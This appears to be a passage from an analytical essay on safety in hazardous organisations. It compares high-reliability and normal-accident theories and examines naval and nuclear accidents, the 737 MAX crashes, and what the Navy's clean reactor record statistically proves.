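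In 1999 Weick and two colleagues listed five traits of *high-reliability organizations*, which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected:

- *Preoccupation with failure.* People treat small errors as warnings. If someone catches a wrong weight before a landing, the crew asks how the mistake arose.
- *Reluctance to simplify.* They don't settle for the easiest explanation. An aircraft that fails to identify itself may be hostile, or the ship's own equipment may be broken.
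- *Sensitivity to operations.* They keep track of what is happening now, which may differ from the plan.
- *Commitment to resilience.* They practise recovering from trouble, such as rigging a net to catch a jet that has lost its hook.
- *Deference to expertise.* The person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

Managers in other fields, including hospitals, took up the list, as Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals?* illustrates. Roberts finds it disconcerting that the abbreviation "HRO" has become a marketing label. She concedes that researchers still don't agree on a definition. Most begin by picking organisations they already think are reliable, and without a comparison group they can't tell which habits matter. Roberts retells a probably invented story about a gun crew in which one soldier always stood aside with his arm out and his fist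 clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran recognised the pose as the one for holding the horses, which the army no longer used.

### Perrow's normal accidents and Sagan's near misses

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after Three Mile Island, Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion about systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack in which to stop it. Operators can't put off dealing with the heat in a reactor core, whereas a post office is fairly loosely coupled, because a sack of letters can wait until tomorrow while someone mends the sorting machine.

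Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its operators can neither foresee nor stop in time. He called this a *normal accident*. It may be very rare, but it results from the way the system is built and can happen without unusual carelessness. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces that handled them had money, spare equipment, strict discipline and constant training, and had never detonated a weapon by accident. Sagan still found a series of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk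 Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

Sagan was also troubled by how such events were handled afterwards. The people best placed to report a near miss were often the ones it would embarrass, and their superiors had reasons to present it as proof that the safeguards worked. Discipline and loyalty, which the Berkeley group saw as strengths, could therefore keep an organisation from learning. The Navy's cheating at Charleston fits this pattern. Ynet's *Fire aboard USS Ford worse than Navy disclosed, footage shows* (2026) may describe a more recent example. It reports extensive damage to a carrier during operations against Iran, although in wartime a navy also has military reasons for saying little about damage.

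### Are carriers as complex as the researchers thought?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, mainly engineering researchers, criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They accepted Perrow's general point that complexity makes accidents more likely, but objected that he rated whole industries even though engineers can build reactors or aircraft with more or less coupling. Perrow also acknowledged that he might have judged some industries to be loosely coupled partly because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular.

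Leveson and colleagues think the Berkeley group made the opposite mistake by treating its organisations as tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart to give themselves time to correct errors. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings, send jets elsewhere or cancel the day's flying. The crew has less slack when the ship is far from land and a jet is short of fuel, but Leveson and colleagues are right that the slack exists and that deliberate choices create it.

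The junior sailor's right to stop a landing depends on this slack. He can only call a landing off, and a jet that goes round again is nearly always safe, so he doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The right to stop is therefore much less useful where stopping is itself dangerous.

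They also argue that reliability and safety are different. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but reliable components can cause an accident together. When the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. Following its specification, the software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and switched off the engines. The craft crashed although no part had failed. Having three people check an engine setting protects against one person's slip, but it won't reveal a mistake in the design that all three are following.

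Finally, Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can copy the carriers. Members of the Berkeley project wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". A crew can hold this knowledge between them even if no individual knows the whole job. But where such knowledge exists, standard engineering methods can already do much to reduce the risk, and it is harder to be safe when nobody has it. Carrier technology had also changed slowly, and the researchers visited in peacetime, when landing aircraft safely did not conflict with winning a battle.

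The critics overstate their case about peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues saw the Navy cut training to save money, and suggested that an overambitious exercise had contributed to *Enterprise* running aground off San Diego. The critics' point about technology is stronger. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy also introduced angled decks, better landing aids and more dependable aircraft in that period, so the two totals don't show how much of the improvement came from organisation.

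### The Berkeley group's replies

Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin answered Perrow and Sagan in 1994. They denied having claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how a few organisations performed unusually well, but had not shown that the same practices would be enough elsewhere. They also stressed that those practices were expensive and hard to keep up. La Porte called his reply to Sagan *A Strawman Speaks Up* because he thought Sagan had turned the researchers' observations into a theory they didn't hold. La Porte and Rochlin thought the two approaches addressed different questions and could both be useful.

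The replies came after the papers Leveson criticises but before her critique, and they answer only part of it. They do narrow the dispute with Perrow, since an organisation can have fewer accidents than people would expect from its technology and still eventually have a terrible one. The two sides still disagree about how much an organisation can lower the risk, and whether its leaders will hear about the near misses that would show it was rising.

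### The USS Forrestal fire

On 29 July 1967 the crew of USS *Forrestal* was preparing jets for a strike on North Vietnam. When the pilot of a parked fighter switched from external to internal power, an electrical surge fired one of the plane's rockets. The rocket crossed the deck and ruptured another jet's fuel tank. Burning fuel spread under aircraft loaded with bombs, and about a minute and a half later the first bomb exploded. That explosion killed most of the specialist firefighters on the deck, and 134 people died in all.

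Two safeguards should have stopped the rocket from firing. The rules required ordnance crews to leave its electrical plug disconnected until the jet reached the catapult, and a safety pin was meant to block the firing current. But connecting plugs at the catapult could delay a launch, so a committee aboard had let crews connect them earlier, on the assumption that the pin would stay in place. Navy investigators concluded that the pin had probably come out, and that wind could blow such pins loose.

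The bombs were old, and exploded sooner in a fire than the newer ones the firefighters knew. After the explosions, sailors without proper training took over the hoses, and some sprayed seawater that washed away the foam others had laid to smother the fuel. Too few of *Forrestal*'s crew knew how to fight such a fire, so a single explosion could kill most of those who did.

The Navy responded by teaching firefighting much more widely, fitting carriers with systems that spray foam over the flight deck and developing bombs that withstand heat for longer. Later crews therefore had more people who could fight a fire and more time to do so before bombs exploded. These changes did not prevent the next fire, in January 1969, when exhaust from an aircraft starting unit overheated a rocket of the same type aboard *Enterprise*. The fire and explosions killed 28 people.

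### The Truman strike group

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts fought Yemen's Houthi forces. The group lost three fighters, one of them to a missile fired by the group itself, and the carrier hit a merchant ship, but everyone survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigations, which offer a wartime test of practices that the Berkeley group had seen in peacetime.

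On 22 December the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two jets returning to the carrier *Truman* for enemy missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Two systems that should have prevented this had been unreliable for weeks: *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16, which shares the positions of ships and aircraft. The cruiser's watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and according to The Washington Times (2025) the new operators did not know that IFF had failed.

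The screens therefore showed the jets as unknown contacts. An operator who knew about the fault could have suspected the ship's own equipment when no reply came. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The news agency AP describes the crew as poorly trained and too reliant on its technology. But better training would not have fixed the IFF software. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer who said the software problem affected other ships as well.

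*Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official complained that they had trained together for just two days before the deployment, with no time to try a different approach when something didn't work. The investigators found too little "forceful backup", the habit of speaking up that the Navy's reactor instructors teach. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options.

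The officer directing the battle watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. Leveson and colleagues identified this difficulty. Wrongly stopping a landing loses the crew a few minutes, but wrongly stopping a ship from firing during a missile attack may lose them the ship.

In February *Truman* was behind schedule and approaching the Suez Canal so fast that it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop. It struck a merchant ship. According to the investigators' report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, an impact 100 feet further forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep. Sailors told investigators about a "just get it done" culture. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps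 from Truman CSG* (2025), a senior official maintains that the Navy learned from two collisions that killed 17 sailors in 2017, but admits that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled.

In April the bridge ordered sharp turns to avoid a missile. Nobody warned the sailors who were moving a jet in the hangar, and it slid overboard with its wheels turning while the sailor in the cockpit tried to brake. The deck was dirtier and more slippery than usual because combat flying had interrupted the regular scrubbing. The Navy said every action was within standard procedures, which makes this a good example of an accident arising from how separate tasks combined. It named brake failure as the primary cause, but investigators couldn't examine the sunken jet to find out why the brakes didn't hold. They still recommended removing the cockpit sailor's qualification because of gaps in "required knowledge and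 system understanding".

In May an arresting gear cable gave way as a jet landed, and the jet went into the sea. Maintenance crews had left out a part that held a connecting pin in place, and the pin worked loose over at least 50 landings. The Berkeley researchers had watched many people check this equipment's settings. Those checks can confirm that an engine is set for the right weight, but they don't cover whether crews assembled it correctly. Investigators found low staffing, limited knowledge and inadequate training among the maintenance crews. *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators also blamed poor motivation and thought easy access to Wi-Fi might be making it worse.

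In defence of the Berkeley account, many of these faults were failures to do what the researchers had recommended. Rochlin and colleagues had insisted on enough training time at sea and warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation that hated to admit it wasn't ready. But if researchers count good years as evidence for the five traits, and explain accidents by saying that the traits were missing, no accident can count against the theory. To test it, they would need to rate each ship on the traits before it sailed. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, since another safe year never disproves a prediction that an accident will happen eventually.

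The admiral who commanded the fleet wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the group had accumulated, given the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. That required working out what weaknesses in equipment and crews could do together. He may also have lacked some of the facts, because according to TWZ, news of the cruiser's system failures did not properly reach people higher in the chain of command. Seeing how weaknesses could combine takes more knowledge than any single sailor's task requires, and the way a strike group divides its work can hide these combinations.

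The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in its ships' combat system and has begun 15 training initiatives. In the 2026 financial year it had 16 aviation accidents in its most serious class, the most since 2014, according to *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Walsh, 2026). That total covers all of naval aviation and is not adjusted for hours flown.

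## How gaps in operators' knowledge have led to accidents

The new watch aboard USS *Gettysburg* mistook friendly jets for missiles partly because nobody had told them that a piece of their equipment had failed. Missing knowledge did more harm in five other accidents: at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear power stations, aboard the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, and in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Each crew was qualified but didn't know a fact about the machine that would have changed what they did, though in most cases somebody else already knew it.

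### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, a pressurised-water plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the primary loop, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The plant worked as designed until the pressure dropped and the valve, which should have closed, stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

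The operators relied on a lamp in the control room that seemed to show that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. If the operators had known the valve was open, they could have stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

The operators also had two gauge readings that seemed to conflict. The pressure in the loop was falling, as it would with a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, as it would if the loop had too much water. They had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, which they called "going solid", because the loop would then lose the steam that steadies its pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons a minute, which the operators cut to less than 100.

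In fact the loop was losing water. At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 650°F (343°C). At 1,300 pounds per square inch it boils at about 577°F (303°C), which was close to the temperature of the water leaving the core. As the pressure fell, some of the water in the loop turned to steam, which took up more room and pushed water up into the pressuriser. The operators didn't realise that a leak at the top of the pressuriser can make the water level inside it rise while the core runs short of water.

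The operators might have noticed their mistake from other instruments. The pipe beyond the relief valve had a temperature sensor, and a procedure required operators to close the block valve if the reading went above 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that for weeks and nobody had closed the valve, so a high reading no longer seemed to mean much. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The control room displayed pressure and temperature separately, and nothing showed that the two readings together meant the water was boiling.

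The Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. The metal tubes holding the fuel failed in about 90 percent of the rods. Nearly all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants supplied by the same company, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers, according to the President's Commission on the accident. One stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The water level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote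 a memo, 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

The utility had installed the misleading lamp in response to an earlier failure in 1978, when the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. Somebody had recognised that the operators needed to know the valve's position but had connected the lamp to the wrong signal.

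### The ex-Navy crew

All four men on shift in the control room when the accident began had trained in the Navy's nuclear programme. Their mistake shows that a background in reactor theory is not enough, though four people are too few to judge Navy training in general.

Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that training and poor procedures had told the operators at Three Mile Island to respond to the symptoms they saw by reducing the flow of cooling water. The Commission likewise called some of the procedures confusing and said that operators could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing. A common explanation, which may also be partly right, is that the Navy had earlier taught the operators to fear a full pressuriser. Submarine reactors are much smaller than Three Mile Island's and give off far less heat after a shutdown, so a submarine crew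 may have more to fear from a full pressuriser than from a brief shortage of cooling water.

The operators knew in general terms that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. But nobody had trained them specifically in the danger of boiling in the core, or told them that a stuck relief valve counts as a leak. The Navy's rules allow for this problem by requiring sailors who join a new ship to qualify again on its plant.

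More training was therefore a sensible remedy if it covered this plant's likely faults. The Commission found that the operators' training was perhaps adequate for normal running but included too little on serious accidents. Regulators had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 federal study had found that small leaks were much more likely. After the accident, the NRC could require plants to review the training of technicians, maintenance staff and supervisors as well as licensed operators. Plants also adopted symptom-based procedures and installed instruments that show the relief valve's actual position and how close the coolant is to boiling.

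### Chernobyl

Just after 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 in Soviet Ukraine began testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the button that should have shut down the reactor. Three seconds later, according to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, alarms signalled a runaway rise in power. The operating log recorded severe shocks and control rods that stopped before they were fully inserted.

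The operators at Chernobyl believed that inserting the control rods would reduce the reactor's power. In this reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK, inserting them could briefly increase it. The main account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7. In it, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings.

An RBMK slows neutrons with graphite and uses water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs neutrons, so losing water can raise reactivity. Most control rods had a length of graphite, called a *displacer*, hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod, the displacer kept water out of the space the absorber had left. With the rod fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. When the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed out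 the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core.

This *positive scram effect* mattered most when many rods were fully raised, and that night nearly all of them were. The reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power and then dropped to 30 megawatts of heat. During this time it accumulated xenon-135, a neutron-absorbing product of the chain reaction, and the operators pulled out more rods to compensate. They could raise the power only to 200 megawatts, well below the 700 the test procedure required, but they went ahead with the test.

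They did have a rule against withdrawing too many rods. The *operating reactivity margin* expressed the absorbing power left in the core as a number of rods, and the crew had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15. But the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. It also became unreliable during the test, so the operator probably didn't know the margin at the critical time.

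The crew also knew only part of the reason for the rule. According to an account from the plant's side in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the margin was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that boiling would raise reactivity more strongly with fewer rods in the core. An operator who thinks breaking a rule will make the power uneven may take a risk they would not take if they knew it could make the reactor explode.

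Boiling could add a large amount of reactivity. A small share of a reactor's neutrons emerge with a delay, and normal control depends on them. If the added reactivity exceeds that share, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, losing all the water would have added four to five times that amount. The design documents had wrongly said that boiling would lower reactivity.

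The plant had some warning about the rods. According to a Soviet commission whose report IAEA reprints, physicists measured the positive scram effect in late 1983 during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would restrict how many rods operators could fully withdraw. He never did so, and nobody put the restriction in the operating instructions. People seem to have assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Even the limit he proposed, of 150 fully raised rods, could have left reactivity rising in the lower core when the rods went in.

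The IAEA's advisers did not know for certain what started the power surge. The pumps were slowing as the turbine lost speed, so extra boiling probably added some reactivity. The rods were probably also a decisive factor. The advisers thought the exact trigger mattered little because designers should have corrected both faults.

Less than a month and a half after the accident, the Soviet authorities announced changes to the remaining reactors. Engineers fitted new rods without the column of water at the bottom and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added 24 rods that could enter the core in about 2.5 seconds, installed fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of boiling, and put a numerical display of the margin in the control room.

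### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines from a touch-screen console. The captain ordered the crew to move engine control to the next console, the lee helm, so that two sailors could share the work. The crew moved the steering there as well, without realising it.

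The helmsman reported a loss of steering when the ship stopped responding. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, says that steering was available throughout, but the helmsman did not know which console was controlling it. The crew had put the system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidentally moving control to another console.

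The crew had a similar misunderstanding about the engines. The sailor at the lee helm meant to slow both propellers but slowed only the port one, so the faster starboard propeller helped push the ship to port. While the crew tried to recover the steering, sailors at the emergency station in the stern also briefly turned the rudder to port. *McCain* swung into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and the ships collided at 5:24. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, as WorkBoat reports.

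Training and procedures had left the crew badly prepared. According to the board's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker, the touch screens' design made the errors more likely, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Some of the sailors on watch were temporarily assigned from a cruiser with a different steering system. Several were severely fatigued, according to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’*.

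*McCain*'s touch screens let the crew move control to another station without moving any machinery. But they also made it harder to see who was steering and whether the throttles matched, which anyone on the bridge can see on a ship with one wheel and one pair of throttle levers. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that the Navy planned to start replacing the digital throttles with physical ones in 2020, after a survey found that sailors preferred them. Physical levers make mismatched engines easier to spot, but they don't show a helmsman which console is steering, so the board also recommended better training and written instructions for transferring control.

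### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some rare conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about aviation safety, explains that Boeing wanted to avoid a new aircraft certification and extra pilot training.

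On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that made the nose seem about 20 degrees higher than it was. Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers used only the sensor on its own side, according to Code7700, so the correct reading from the other sensor couldn't stop MCAS.

The pilots felt the control column shake to warn of a stall, saw their speed and altitude readings disagree, and found that the nose kept dropping. The captain raised it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, but each time MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The head of the Indonesian investigation said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included MCAS (FOX 13 Seattle, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

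The pilots could have stopped MCAS by using cockpit switches to cut the power to the tail's electric motor, and 737 pilots had a procedure for doing this if the tail moved by itself. Boeing expected crews to recognise the situation and, following guidance from US regulators, had assumed they would respond within three seconds. But pilots usually pictured that fault as continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain adjusted the tail with his own switch and then started again. In Rasmussen's terms, the pilots had a suitable rule but did not recognise that it applied. The investigators' report, quoted by AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, said the malfunction caused a series of interactions that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

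The same aircraft had behaved this way the previous evening. That crew, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, used the switches and reached Jakarta safely. But they left the stall warning and their use of the switches out of the maintenance log, so the mechanics and the next crew didn't have the most useful clues. Maintenance staff had also failed to notice that the sensor was miscalibrated.

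After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. But on 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots appear to have cut the power to the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup hand wheel for adjusting the tail. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

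The Ethiopian pilots therefore had information that the Lion Air pilots lacked, but not enough height, time or practice to use it. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. US regulators required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

### Blaming operators for designers' failures

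Many people have argued that operators took the blame for designers' and managers' failures. A Soviet court imprisoned Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test. The US Navy court-martialled *McCain*'s captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the console, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But the board found that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, according to The Maritime Executive.

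The evidence suggests that the operators were not unusually careless, and that replacing them with other competent people would not have removed the danger. The Davis-Besse operators made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island. Soviet psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better or worse than the staff at other nuclear plants. The first Lion Air crew did better, but they had an extra pilot to help work out what was wrong.

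The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but said this did not explain the fundamental causes. It blamed the training, procedures and control room, and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. It considered such an accident "eventually inevitable" given those faults. Perrow reached a similar conclusion in his theory of normal accidents, but the Commission described faults that people could have fixed, some quite cheaply.

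The judgement on Chernobyl changed even more. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers largely accepted the Soviet claim that operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. In 1992 they found that several of the supposed violations had been allowed. No rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorised the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling system. Normal procedures required the crew to block one of the automatic shutdown signals at low power.

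But the IAEA still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". The operators had let the rod margin fall below the limit and had changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. Even without knowing about the graphite displacers, they could have seen that the reactor was no longer in the condition the test required. The Navy's rule to stop, make the plant safe and report the problem would have applied here.

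Dyatlov disagreed with the advisers. In a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International, he said it was no use explaining the reactor's destructive behaviour to operators if the reactor could explode in conditions they could not avoid, and that the only answer was to prohibit its operation. This is a strong argument about the design, but it doesn't excuse continuing with an altered test. Albright, by contrast, worries that blaming the aircraft for the 737 MAX accidents will distract pilots from their own need for better training.

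Designers and managers created most of these gaps, and punishing operators did little to close them. Blaming designers and managers instead doesn't close them either. Someone still has to decide whether the operator needs a better display, more information, a different machine or more practice.

### Choosing a remedy

A display is the best remedy when the missing fact can change from minute to minute, such as whether a valve is open or which console is steering. Disclosure means telling operators something that makers or managers already know about the machine, such as the existence of MCAS. Training is necessary when people have to recognise a combination of signs or act quickly. If operators would have almost no time to act, as at Chernobyl after they pressed the shutdown button, engineers have to change the design.

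The warning signs in the table are easier to see in hindsight, because a large organisation receives many reports of problems that never lead to an accident. But several of these signs were hard to misread. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Lion Air, the same fault had already appeared on the reactor or aircraft that later had the accident.

| Accident | What the operators did not know | How the gap showed beforehand | What addressed it |
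|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve was open, and the pressuriser's level could rise while the core lost water | Valves had stuck open nine times, and another crew had cut the emergency flow | **Display:** valve position and closeness to boiling. **Training:** small leaks |
| Chernobyl | Inserting fully raised rods could add reactivity, and a low rod margin made boiling more dangerous | Physicists had measured the rod effect in 1983, and operators knew only part of the reason for the margin rule | **Design:** new rods, faster shutdown and more absorbers. **Display:** the margin in the control room |
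| USS *John S. McCain* | The lee helm had the steering, and only one propeller was slowing | The written procedures did not explain the transfer, and some sailors had come from a ship with different controls | **Training:** transferring control, with clearer instructions. **Design:** physical throttles |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS existed and could act repeatedly on one faulty sensor (Lion Air) | The manual left MCAS out, and the previous crew had fought the same fault | **Disclosure:** after the first crash, but not enough alone. **Design:** two sensors and weaker MCAS. **Training:** simulator practice |

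## Judging safety from tests and operating records

Anyone who had counted the stuck relief valves before the accident at Three Mile Island would have known of the danger without taking a valve apart. People can also use an operating record to argue that a machine is safe without understanding its internals. The strength of that argument depends on how long the record is, what counts as a failure, and whether the machine will keep operating under the same conditions.

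### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has one of the longest such records. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, by December 2024 the Navy's reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 *reactor-years* (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year) and driven ships more than 177 million miles, and there had "never been a reactor accident". *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* (Jones, 2025), a Navy news story, gives a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors by August 2025. *Access anywhere, anytime* (Houston, 2026), by the programme's director, gives a newer mileage of more than 179 million.

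Comparing naval and civilian reactors by reactor-years alone would be misleading. NASA (2003), which studied the Navy's safety practices to improve its own, gave the Navy's total as 5,400 reactor-years. The total has since grown by about 100 a year in a fleet of about 100 reactors, so it apparently includes time in port. Crews normally shut reactors down soon after mooring. The U.S. Government's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, written for Japan in the mid-2000s, reports that carrier reactors average less than 15 percent of full power over the ship's life. Civilian reactors normally run near full power, which leaves more heat to remove after a shutdown, but naval reactors have to change power quickly and often.

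### What counts as an accident

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, with 228 people aboard. Neither loss counts as a reactor accident. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that repeated surveys of the wrecks, most recently in 1998, found no sign that radioactivity had escaped from the fuel. The surveys did find cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike metal worn from the plant's pipes and other surfaces. It had leaked from the cooling systems into the sediment, where the highest reading was less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity.

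A "reactor accident" therefore seems to mean damage to the core or a harmful release. This definition is sensible for people who live near a naval harbour, but a submariner might want a broader one, because the reactor shutdown aboard *Thresher* may have protected the reactor and still helped to sink the submarine.

The programme also records much smaller events. NASA describes a triangle with a reactor accident at the top and, below it, incidents, near misses and deficiencies. After an incident, the ship's captain must send a written report directly to the programme's director. Government auditors reviewing the programme in 1991 read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from its nine land-based prototype reactors. Most concerned minor matters such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. These reports are useful evidence because a rise in small failures can reveal a problem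 before there is an accident. They also show that staff on land were willing to report small mistakes, which is less worrying than if there had been no reports at all.

### Who does the counting

The US Navy's reactor programme counts its own accidents. Its director is responsible for reactor safety and also sets and enforces the safety standards, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2016). Outsiders have checked parts of the record. Congress's audit office, GAO, examined radiation records going back to 1967 and found no evidence that anyone in the programme had exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem a year. Several states monitor the harbours, and Japan has taken its own samples since 1964. The US Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed American harbours, but its latest reports date from 2005. The Navy's own laboratories analysed 1,306 samples of harbour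 sediment in 2025 and found no cobalt-60 in any of them.

Harbour samples would probably expose a large leak, but they wouldn't reveal a damaged core if the radioactivity stayed aboard. Radioactivity would have to pass through the fuel, the welded primary loop, the reactor compartment and the hull to reach the water. Engineers who examine used cores would have a good chance of noticing such damage. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Admiral William Houston (2026) explains that they compare each core's performance with the designers' predictions. However, those engineers work for the programme. A serious accident would be hard to hide for decades from crews, shipyards and laboratories, so the claim of a clean record is credible, although outsiders can verify only part of it.

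### How much a clean record proves

If every reactor-year has the same small chance *p* of an accident, independently of other years, the probability of *n* reactor-years without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so if *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, and the shortcut the *rule of three*.

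For 7,600 reactor-years, the bound is 3/7,600, or about 0.0004 accidents per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 97 reactors would average about 0.038 accidents a year, or one every 26 years. The table shows how likely the Navy's record would be at several possible accident rates.

| True accident rate | Chance of a clean record over 7,600 reactor-years | Average wait for an accident with 97 reactors |
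|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 0.05% | 10 years |
| 1 in 2,500 | 5% | 26 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 103 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | 1,031 years |

The record practically rules out the first rate but can't distinguish well between the last two. The Navy's reactors may be far safer than the upper bound, but the count alone can't establish that. American regulators use one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for civilian plants. The Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years with a clean record to demonstrate that rate. Its present fleet would reach that total in about 230 years.

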